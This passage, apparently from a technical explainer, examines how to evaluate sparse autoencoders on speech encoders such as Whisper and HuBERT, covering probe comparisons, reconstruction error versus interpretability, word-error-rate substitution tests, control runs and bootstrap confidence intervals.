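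The SAEs did better when the probe could use only two features. On 21 properties labelled by people, such as whispering and accent, they beat principal components on average in all six systems. This suggests that their advantage comes from gathering some properties into a few features. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Diwan and colleagues took each SAE feature's maximum over a recording but averaged the activations for the other methods.

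*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* similarly reports that a hallucination classifier's AUC levelled off after the 50 to 100 most useful SAE features.

In the largest test of SAE probes, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification datasets to test whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improved results on language models. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes had no advantage with scarce or unbalanced data either. The original activations are the better starting point for anyone who only needs a classifier.

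### Low error and readable features

A dictionary can reconstruct every vector perfectly without having interpretable features. For example, it could have one feature for the positive values of each of the 768 coordinates and another for the negative values. With ReLU and no sparsity constraint, these 1,536 features reproduce any vector exactly, but they are no easier to interpret than the original coordinates. Limiting the number of active features rules out this solution but does not ensure that the learned features are meaningful.

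An SAE can explain most of the variance in its input and still miss most of the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report SAEs that explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features on artificial data, where the true features are known. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real speech activations, but no one can run the same check on them because their true features are unknown.

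In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra and colleagues audited seven frozen audio encoders. Besides SAEs, they trained transcoders, which predict the next layer's activations through a set of sparse features. The best transcoder reached an explained variance of 0.998. Yet Whisper small had no class-specific routing, meaning no paths between layers whose features served a single class of sound. Across the layer transitions they recorded, explained variance had a correlation of only 0.123 with monosemanticity, the degree to which a feature responds to one thing, and so accounted for about 1.5% of its variation.

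The 0.998 is less impressive than it sounds because each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so much of the next layer's vector is already in the current one. If the added part is 5% of the variance, copying the input would explain about 95%. The weak correlation could also reflect a narrow range of scores, if nearly all the transcoders predicted well.

The result for Whisper also depends on the classes. A feature for "s" would fire in almost any recording of speech, so it could fail a test based on sound categories or emotions and still be easy for a phonetician to label. The audit still shows a difference between encoders that reconstruction error alone would not reveal. CLAP-HTSAT, which learns to match sounds with written descriptions, concentrated the evidence for a label in about eight SAE features on average, while the speech encoders spread it over broader, less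 specific sets.

Low error is necessary for a faithful dictionary, because no feature can account for what the reconstruction leaves out. But low error doesn't make the features easy to interpret, and reducing it further can make them harder to interpret, as the fragmented emotion features in the wider text-to-speech SAE suggest.

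## Word error rate when the recogniser runs on reconstructions

Running the recogniser on reconstructions instead of the original activations shows how many extra mistakes it makes. A normalised error of 0.15 doesn't directly measure this, or whether Whisper can still distinguish "dog" from "log". Sadov proposed the substitution test for Whisper in 2024. Two papers from 2026 report the resulting word error rates (WERs), both for the SAEs from the AudioSAE project.

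### Running the test

For Whisper, the procedure is as follows:

1. Attach a hook to one encoder layer. A hook is a short function that runs when the layer finishes and can replace its output.
2. Run a recording through the encoder. At the chosen layer, the hook receives 1,500 activation vectors.
3. Apply the normalisation from SAE training, and store each vector's original length.
4. Encode every frame with the threshold saved after training, then decode the active features.
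5. Reverse the normalisation and return the result. The remaining encoder layers and the decoder run as usual.
6. Transcribe with fixed settings, such as a set language, no beam search and a temperature of zero, so that the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token.
7. Standardise the reference and the transcript with the same code for every run.
8. Add up the errors over all recordings and divide by the total number of reference words.

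Averaging the WERs of individual recordings gives a different result from step 8. If a four-word recording has two errors and a 36-word recording has none, the average is 25%, but the WER over all 40 words is 5%.

A useful first check is to have the hook return the original vectors. The transcripts should then match those of the unmodified model exactly.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) defines the same operation for language models. Its evaluation keeps the k largest features on every input, even for SAEs trained with a different rule. For a BatchTopK SAE, using the saved threshold is fairer.

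Failing to reverse the normalisation can ruin the results at layer 6 but go unnoticed at layer 12, the last layer. Suppose the vectors at layer 6 have length 20 and each later layer adds a vector of length 5. If the hook returns vectors of length 1, the added vectors will be much longer than the reconstructions. At layer 12, the same mistake has almost no effect because Whisper's final normalisation subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes any overall scale.

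Gao and colleagues prepare SAE inputs by subtracting each vector's mean from its entries and scaling the result to length 1. Whisper's final normalisation would discard the mean and length anyway, so the hook only has to restore them at earlier layers. Repeating the test with one average length for all frames shows how much the stored lengths help the SAE.

### Padding frames

The recordings in LibriSpeech test-clean, a standard set of clear audiobook speech, average about 7.4 seconds, so a typical window has about 370 frames of recorded audio and 1,130 frames of padding. The tester has to decide whether to replace the padding frames too.

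Keeping the original padding vectors is reasonable for an SAE that was never trained on padding, but it makes the test easier. Attention in the earlier layers may have copied information about the speech into the padding frames, where the later layers and the decoder can still use it. One can check for this by replacing the speech frames with the mean activation and keeping the original padding. If the recogniser still outputs correct words, the padding carries information about the speech.

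Replacing all 1,500 frames removes that route around the SAE, but a worse transcript may then come from badly reconstructed padding. It is best to report the WER for both versions.

If the program pools a budget of 50 features per frame across each window, as Aparin and colleagues did in their stability test, padding also leaves more features for speech frames. If each padding frame had 10 active features, a speech frame in a typical window would get about 172. A fixed threshold avoids this. The code that Aparin and colleagues released supports both a threshold and a fixed count, but it doesn't include the steering experiments, so we can't tell from it which option or padding treatment produced the published WERs.

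### Published results for Whisper

When Aparin and colleagues inserted an unmodified SAE into Whisper small, the WER on test-clean rose from 5.1% to 5.2%. Their main results come from an SAE on the last layer, but the appendix describes activations taken after layer 8, so it is unclear which layer this figure belongs to. The difference matters because a reconstruction at layer 8 still passes through four more layers.

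*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* covers two models and five test sets: test-clean, test-other (harder audiobook recordings), FLEURS English, FLEURS Chinese, and AISHELL-1 (Mandarin). For Chinese it reports the character error rate (CER). The results with unmodified features are averages over layers, apparently with one layer replaced at a time.

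| Model | Test set | Measure | Original | With SAE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | test-clean | WER | 3.50% | 3.67% | +0.17 |
| Whisper small | test-other | WER | 10.28% | 8.94% | −1.34 |
| Whisper small | FLEURS English | WER | 9.60% | 8.81% | −0.79 |
| Whisper small | FLEURS Chinese | CER | 21.96% | 30.43% | +8.47 |
| Whisper small | AISHELL-1 | CER | 26.98% | 36.04% | +9.06 |
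| Whisper large-v3 | test-clean | WER | 2.11% | 6.55% | +4.44 |
| Whisper large-v3 | test-other | WER | 4.02% | 10.06% | +6.04 |
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS English | WER | 5.75% | 11.55% | +5.80 |
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS Chinese | CER | 9.29% | 19.09% | +9.80 |
| Whisper large-v3 | AISHELL-1 | CER | 10.54% | 21.05% | +10.51 |

The two papers report different baseline WERs for the same model on the same recordings, 5.1% and 3.50%. The gap of 1.6 points is about 16 times the increase that the first paper found after inserting the SAE. Text standardisation is a plausible cause. LibriSpeech references spell out "mister" and all numbers, while Whisper tends to write "Mr." and digits, so many harmless differences would count as errors under a simple standardiser. Different decoding settings could also contribute. A figure from one paper should therefore not serve as the baseline for the other.

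On English, the small model's word error rate (WER) rises little when reconstructions replace its activations. Its average across the twelve layers on test-clean is 3.67%, which also limits how high the WER at any one layer can be. If eleven layers had stayed at 3.50%, the twelfth could have reached only 5.5%. Even if the other eleven had made no errors, layer 1 could not have exceeded 44% with unmodified features. Layer 1 reached 124% when the researchers also changed 25 features to reduce hallucinated text, so most of the damage in that run came from the steering.

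### The average for large-v3

The test-clean WER of large-v3 roughly triples, from 2.11% to an average of 6.55% across its 32 layers, but a few layers could account for the whole increase. One layer at 144% would produce the same average if the other 31 stayed at 2.11%, and so would four layers at about 38% each if the other 28 did.

Runs with altered features make this kind of explanation likely. With ten features changed, the hallucination paper reports a test-clean WER of 2.27% at layer 26 and 2.38% at layer 32. Those runs include both the reconstruction error and the deliberate change, so the reconstruction error alone probably does little harm at either layer. The same setting averages 12.60% over all layers, so WER must be much higher at some of the other layers.

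WER rises by similar amounts on the three English test sets, 4.4 to 6.0 points, although the original rates range from 2.1% to 5.8%. A few layers at which transcription fails almost completely would produce such similar increases, because they would ruin the transcripts of easy and difficult recordings alike.

The published averages don't identify those layers, but Aparin and colleagues have released SAEs for all 32. Testing each one on test-clean means transcribing about five and a half hours of audio 32 times. Plotting WER alongside normalised error for each layer would also show whether the layers with high WER have unusually poor reconstructions. Until someone runs these tests, 6.55% is a poor guide to the WER of any one SAE.

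### The losses on Chinese

The hallucination paper attributes the higher error on Chinese to the lack of Chinese speech in the SAE's training data. The results for Whisper small fit this explanation, since the CER on both Chinese sets rises by eight or nine points while the English error rate barely rises. In large-v3, the English error rate also rises a lot, so the averages alone don't show whether the cause is the missing Chinese data or poor reconstruction at a few layers.

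The run with altered features at layer 26 is more informative. WER on FLEURS English rose slightly, from 5.75% to 6.05%, but CER on FLEURS Chinese rose from 9.29% to 21.47%. The much larger increase on Chinese could come from the reconstruction, or from the altered features if Chinese transcription depends on them more than English does.

Whisper small also made many errors on Chinese without the SAE. If the model is often close to choosing the wrong character, a small disturbance is enough to make it do so. A good test would use a language that was also missing from the SAE's training data but that Whisper transcribes well, perhaps Spanish. If the SAE's reconstructions raise the error rate about as much for Spanish as for English, the missing training data can't be the whole explanation. Training a second SAE on the same total number of frames, including some Chinese speech, would test that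 explanation directly.

### The gain on test-other

Whisper small's WER on test-other falls from 10.28% to 8.94% when the model runs on reconstructions, which is odd because the SAE adds no information. Test-other has about 52,300 words, so this is roughly 700 fewer errors.

One possible explanation for the gain is fewer runaway transcripts, in which the decoder repeats a phrase until it reaches its length limit. Whisper normally retries at a higher temperature when the text is too repetitive, but the researchers decoded greedily with the temperature fixed at zero, so there was no retry. By default, Whisper's code stops after 224 tokens in a window, so one runaway transcript of short words can add around 200 errors. Four fewer runaway transcripts among 2,939 recordings would be enough to explain the gain. On FLEURS English, which has only 647 recordings, one fewer could be enough.

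Some runs without an SAE also beat the baseline. Adding a fixed steering vector to the original activations lowered the WER on test-other to 8.75% at layer 12 and 9.33% at layer 9. This suggests that several kinds of disturbance can remove some of the baseline's errors. Averaged over layers, however, the steering vector lowered the WER only to 10.09%, so a random disturbance may not fully explain the SAE's larger gain.

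The hallucination paper suggests that steering may suppress directions associated with hallucination, but that can't fully explain a gain with unmodified features. The SAE may also discard some variation due to noise or recording quality, which would lower the word error rate on test-other and do little on test-clean.

Nobody has published a test of these explanations, but the transcripts would help distinguish them. If loops are responsible, most of the gain will come from fewer insertions in a handful of recordings, whereas if the SAE reduces noise, many recordings should have fewer wrong words. Repeating the baseline with temperature retries on would also help.

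### Changes that WER misses

A recogniser can behave differently even when its WER on clear speech barely changes. In Aparin and colleagues' experiments, inserting the unmodified SAE changed how Whisper treated background noise. On the noise dataset WHAM, the share of clips with a no-speech probability below 50% fell from 51% to 36%. On two other sound collections, the share changed by only two or three percentage points. Aparin and colleagues leave the WHAM result for further study.

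The change is an improvement in this case, but it shows that a substitution test needs more than clear audiobook speech. A reasonable test set would include noisy speech, a language absent from SAE training, and recordings without speech.

### HuBERT and other encoders

HuBERT has no text decoder, so a substitution test first needs a recognition head, such as a linear layer that scores each letter and a blank symbol on every frame. A standard rule called CTC then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "d d – o o g" becomes "dog".

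Fine-tuning HuBERT together with the head creates a problem because it changes the encoder. An SAE trained on the original encoder may then reconstruct the new activations badly, and the WER would mix that mismatch with the SAE's ordinary error. There are two clean ways to do the test:

- Freeze HuBERT and train only the head on its original activations. This works with the released SAEs, but the recogniser will be less accurate.
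- Fine-tune HuBERT first, then train a new SAE on the fine-tuned encoder.

In both cases, the head must stay fixed during the test, because a head trained on reconstructions could learn to compensate for the SAE's errors. A linear head encodes little information about which words tend to follow one another, so HuBERT's WER may well be more sensitive to reconstruction error than Whisper's.

No one appears to have published the WER of a recogniser running on SAE reconstructions of HuBERT or WavLM activations. Parra, for instance, examined how well a HuBERT SAE's features aligned with phonetic events. The nearest result for other encoders comes from the codec study by Wang and colleagues, who passed SAE reconstructions to the decoders of five audio codecs and transcribed the resulting audio with a separate recogniser, Qwen-ASR. This measures whether another system can still understand the rebuilt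 speech. Their discussion compares steered speech with speech from the unmodified SAE and gives the WERs only as plotted curves, so it doesn't provide a figure for how much the SAE alone adds to the codec's WER.

### Why reconstruction error and WER can differ

Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at each step, so a reconstruction can change the scores without changing the text. Suppose Whisper gives "dog" a probability of 90% and "log" 5%. If the reconstruction changes these to 60% and 30%, the decoder still outputs "dog".

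The decoder can also predict words from context. After "she took the dog for a", the word "walk" is likely even if the vowel is unclear. Context helps much less with a person's name or a string of digits. Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error could therefore have similar WERs on audiobooks and very different ones on telephone numbers.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. For a small error $e$, the change in a token's log-probability is approximately

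$$\Delta \approx g \cdot e,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the activation vector. If $g = (0.1, 5)$, an error of $(1, 0)$ changes the log-probability by 0.1, while an error of $(0, 1)$ changes it by 5. Both have a squared error of 1. At Whisper's last layer, an error that only lengthens or shortens the vector has almost no effect, because the final normalisation removes it.

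There is some direct evidence for this from language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small and measured the change in the model's prediction loss after substitution. These are their results on web text with 6,144 features:

| SAE type | Normalised error | Size of change in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
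| ReLU | 0.064 | 4.66 |
| BatchTopK | 0.061 | 1.74 |
| Gated | 0.092 | 1.42 |

The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs have nearly the same error, but the ReLU SAE changes the loss 2.7 times as much. The gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, has the largest error but changes the loss least. These figures are best treated as illustrative because some of the training runs look unreliable. For example, the TopK SAE's error rose from 0.014 to 0.059 when the dictionary size doubled, then fell to 0.010 when it doubled again.

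WER can also exaggerate a small difference. A slight change in one frame may cause the decoder to loop and add 200 errors, while barely changing the average reconstruction error.

### Control runs

A WER of 3.67% is hard to judge without knowing what a bad reconstruction would do. Replacing every frame with the mean activation provides a lower reference point. The score

$$R = \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{mean}} - \text{WER}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{mean}} - \text{WER}_{\text{original}}}$$

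is 1 if the SAE preserves the original WER and 0 if it does no better than the mean. A separate mean for each of the 1,500 positions is a slightly fairer reference, because it keeps information about position.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of language models that accept audio, provides a precedent. It keeps a selected part of the network, replaces the activations of all other parts with those from a contrasting input, and calculates how much of the original performance remains. It then uses the smallest part that scores above 0.8.

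A cut-off of 0.8 would be far too lenient for speech recognition. If substituting the mean activation produces empty transcripts, the baseline WER is 100%. With an original WER of 3.5%, an SAE could then score 0.8 with a WER of 22.8%. On the same assumption, the published test-clean averages give scores of 0.998 for Whisper small and 0.955 for large-v3. The WER of large-v3 tripled despite its high score, so papers should always report the WERs alongside the score.

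Random noise is a more demanding control. For each frame, measure the length of the SAE's error, then add a random vector of that length to the original activation. The noisy activations have exactly the same squared error as the reconstructions. The ratio

$$D = \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{WER}_{\text{original}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{noise}} - \text{WER}_{\text{original}}}$$

compares the damage. Here is an invented example:

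| Condition | WER | R |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 3.5% | 1.000 |
| SAE reconstructions | 3.7% | 0.998 |
| Noise of equal size | 4.1% | 0.994 |
| Mean activation | 100% | 0.000 |

In this case $D$ is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, so the SAE's errors raise the WER a third as much as noise of the same size does. If $D$ were above 1, the SAE would be losing something the recogniser needs, however small its reconstruction error. The ratio becomes unreliable when noise barely changes the WER, because its denominator is then close to zero.

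Independent noise is an imperfect control because it changes direction on every frame, so attention can average some of it away, while an SAE error may persist throughout a vowel. A stricter control takes the whole sequence of SAE errors from one recording and adds it to the activations of another. This keeps the typical directions and durations of the errors but breaks their connection with the speech.

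### Cross-entropy as a finer measure

The change from 90% to 60% for "dog" is invisible to WER, but cross-entropy registers it. To calculate it, give the decoder the correct text so far, record the probability of the next correct token $w_i$, and average over all $N$ tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, \text{audio}).$$

For the single token "dog", cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Every token contributes to cross-entropy, so it can differ between two SAEs with the same WER. Replacing WER with cross-entropy in the formulas for $R$ and $D$ gives finer versions of both scores.

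LibriSpeech references are in capitals and have no punctuation, a style Whisper would rarely write, so cross-entropy against them would partly measure a mismatch of style. Using the unmodified model's transcript as the correct text avoids this, and it suits a test of whether the SAE preserves the model's behaviour.

Cross-entropy can't replace WER. When cross-entropy is calculated, the decoder receives the correct earlier words at every step, so it can't get stuck repeating words.

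### Is a difference of 0.1 points real?

Aparin and colleagues report WERs of 0.051 and 0.052, a difference of 0.1 percentage points, or about 53 errors in the roughly 52,600 words of test-clean. Because both WERs are rounded, the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to 0.2 points, or about 105 errors.

If errors were independent, a WER of 5.1% on this many words would have a standard error of about 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 between two separate sets of recordings would therefore mean very little. Here, both systems transcribe the same recordings, so a paired comparison can detect much smaller differences. A paired bootstrap works as follows:

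1. For each recording, save the number of reference words and the number of errors with and without the SAE.
2. Draw 2,620 recordings at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate both WERs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

The answer depends on how the 53 errors arise. In these three invented cases, the net increase is the same:

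| Change in the transcripts | Approximate 95% interval, in errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 153 recordings gain an error and 100 lose one | 22 to 84 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| 553 recordings gain an error and 500 lose one | −11 to 117 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| One loop adds 200 errors and 147 recordings lose one | −165 to 470 | −0.3 to 0.9 |

Only the interval in the top row excludes zero. If each affected recording changes by one error, the increase is significant as long as fewer than about 730 recordings change. Neither paper gives intervals for its WERs, so we can't tell which case is closest to the published result.

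Many transcripts can also change with little net change in WER. In the middle row, more than a thousand differ, although the WER moves by only 0.1 points. Scoring the SAE transcripts with the original model's transcripts as the reference reveals these differences.

Test-clean has only 40 speakers, and the recogniser's errors on the same speaker tend to be related. Drawing whole speakers in step 2 therefore gives a more accurate interval for new voices, usually a wider one. The bootstrap also holds the SAE fixed. To check whether the result depends on the training run, the tester has to repeat the substitution with an SAE trained from a different random seed.
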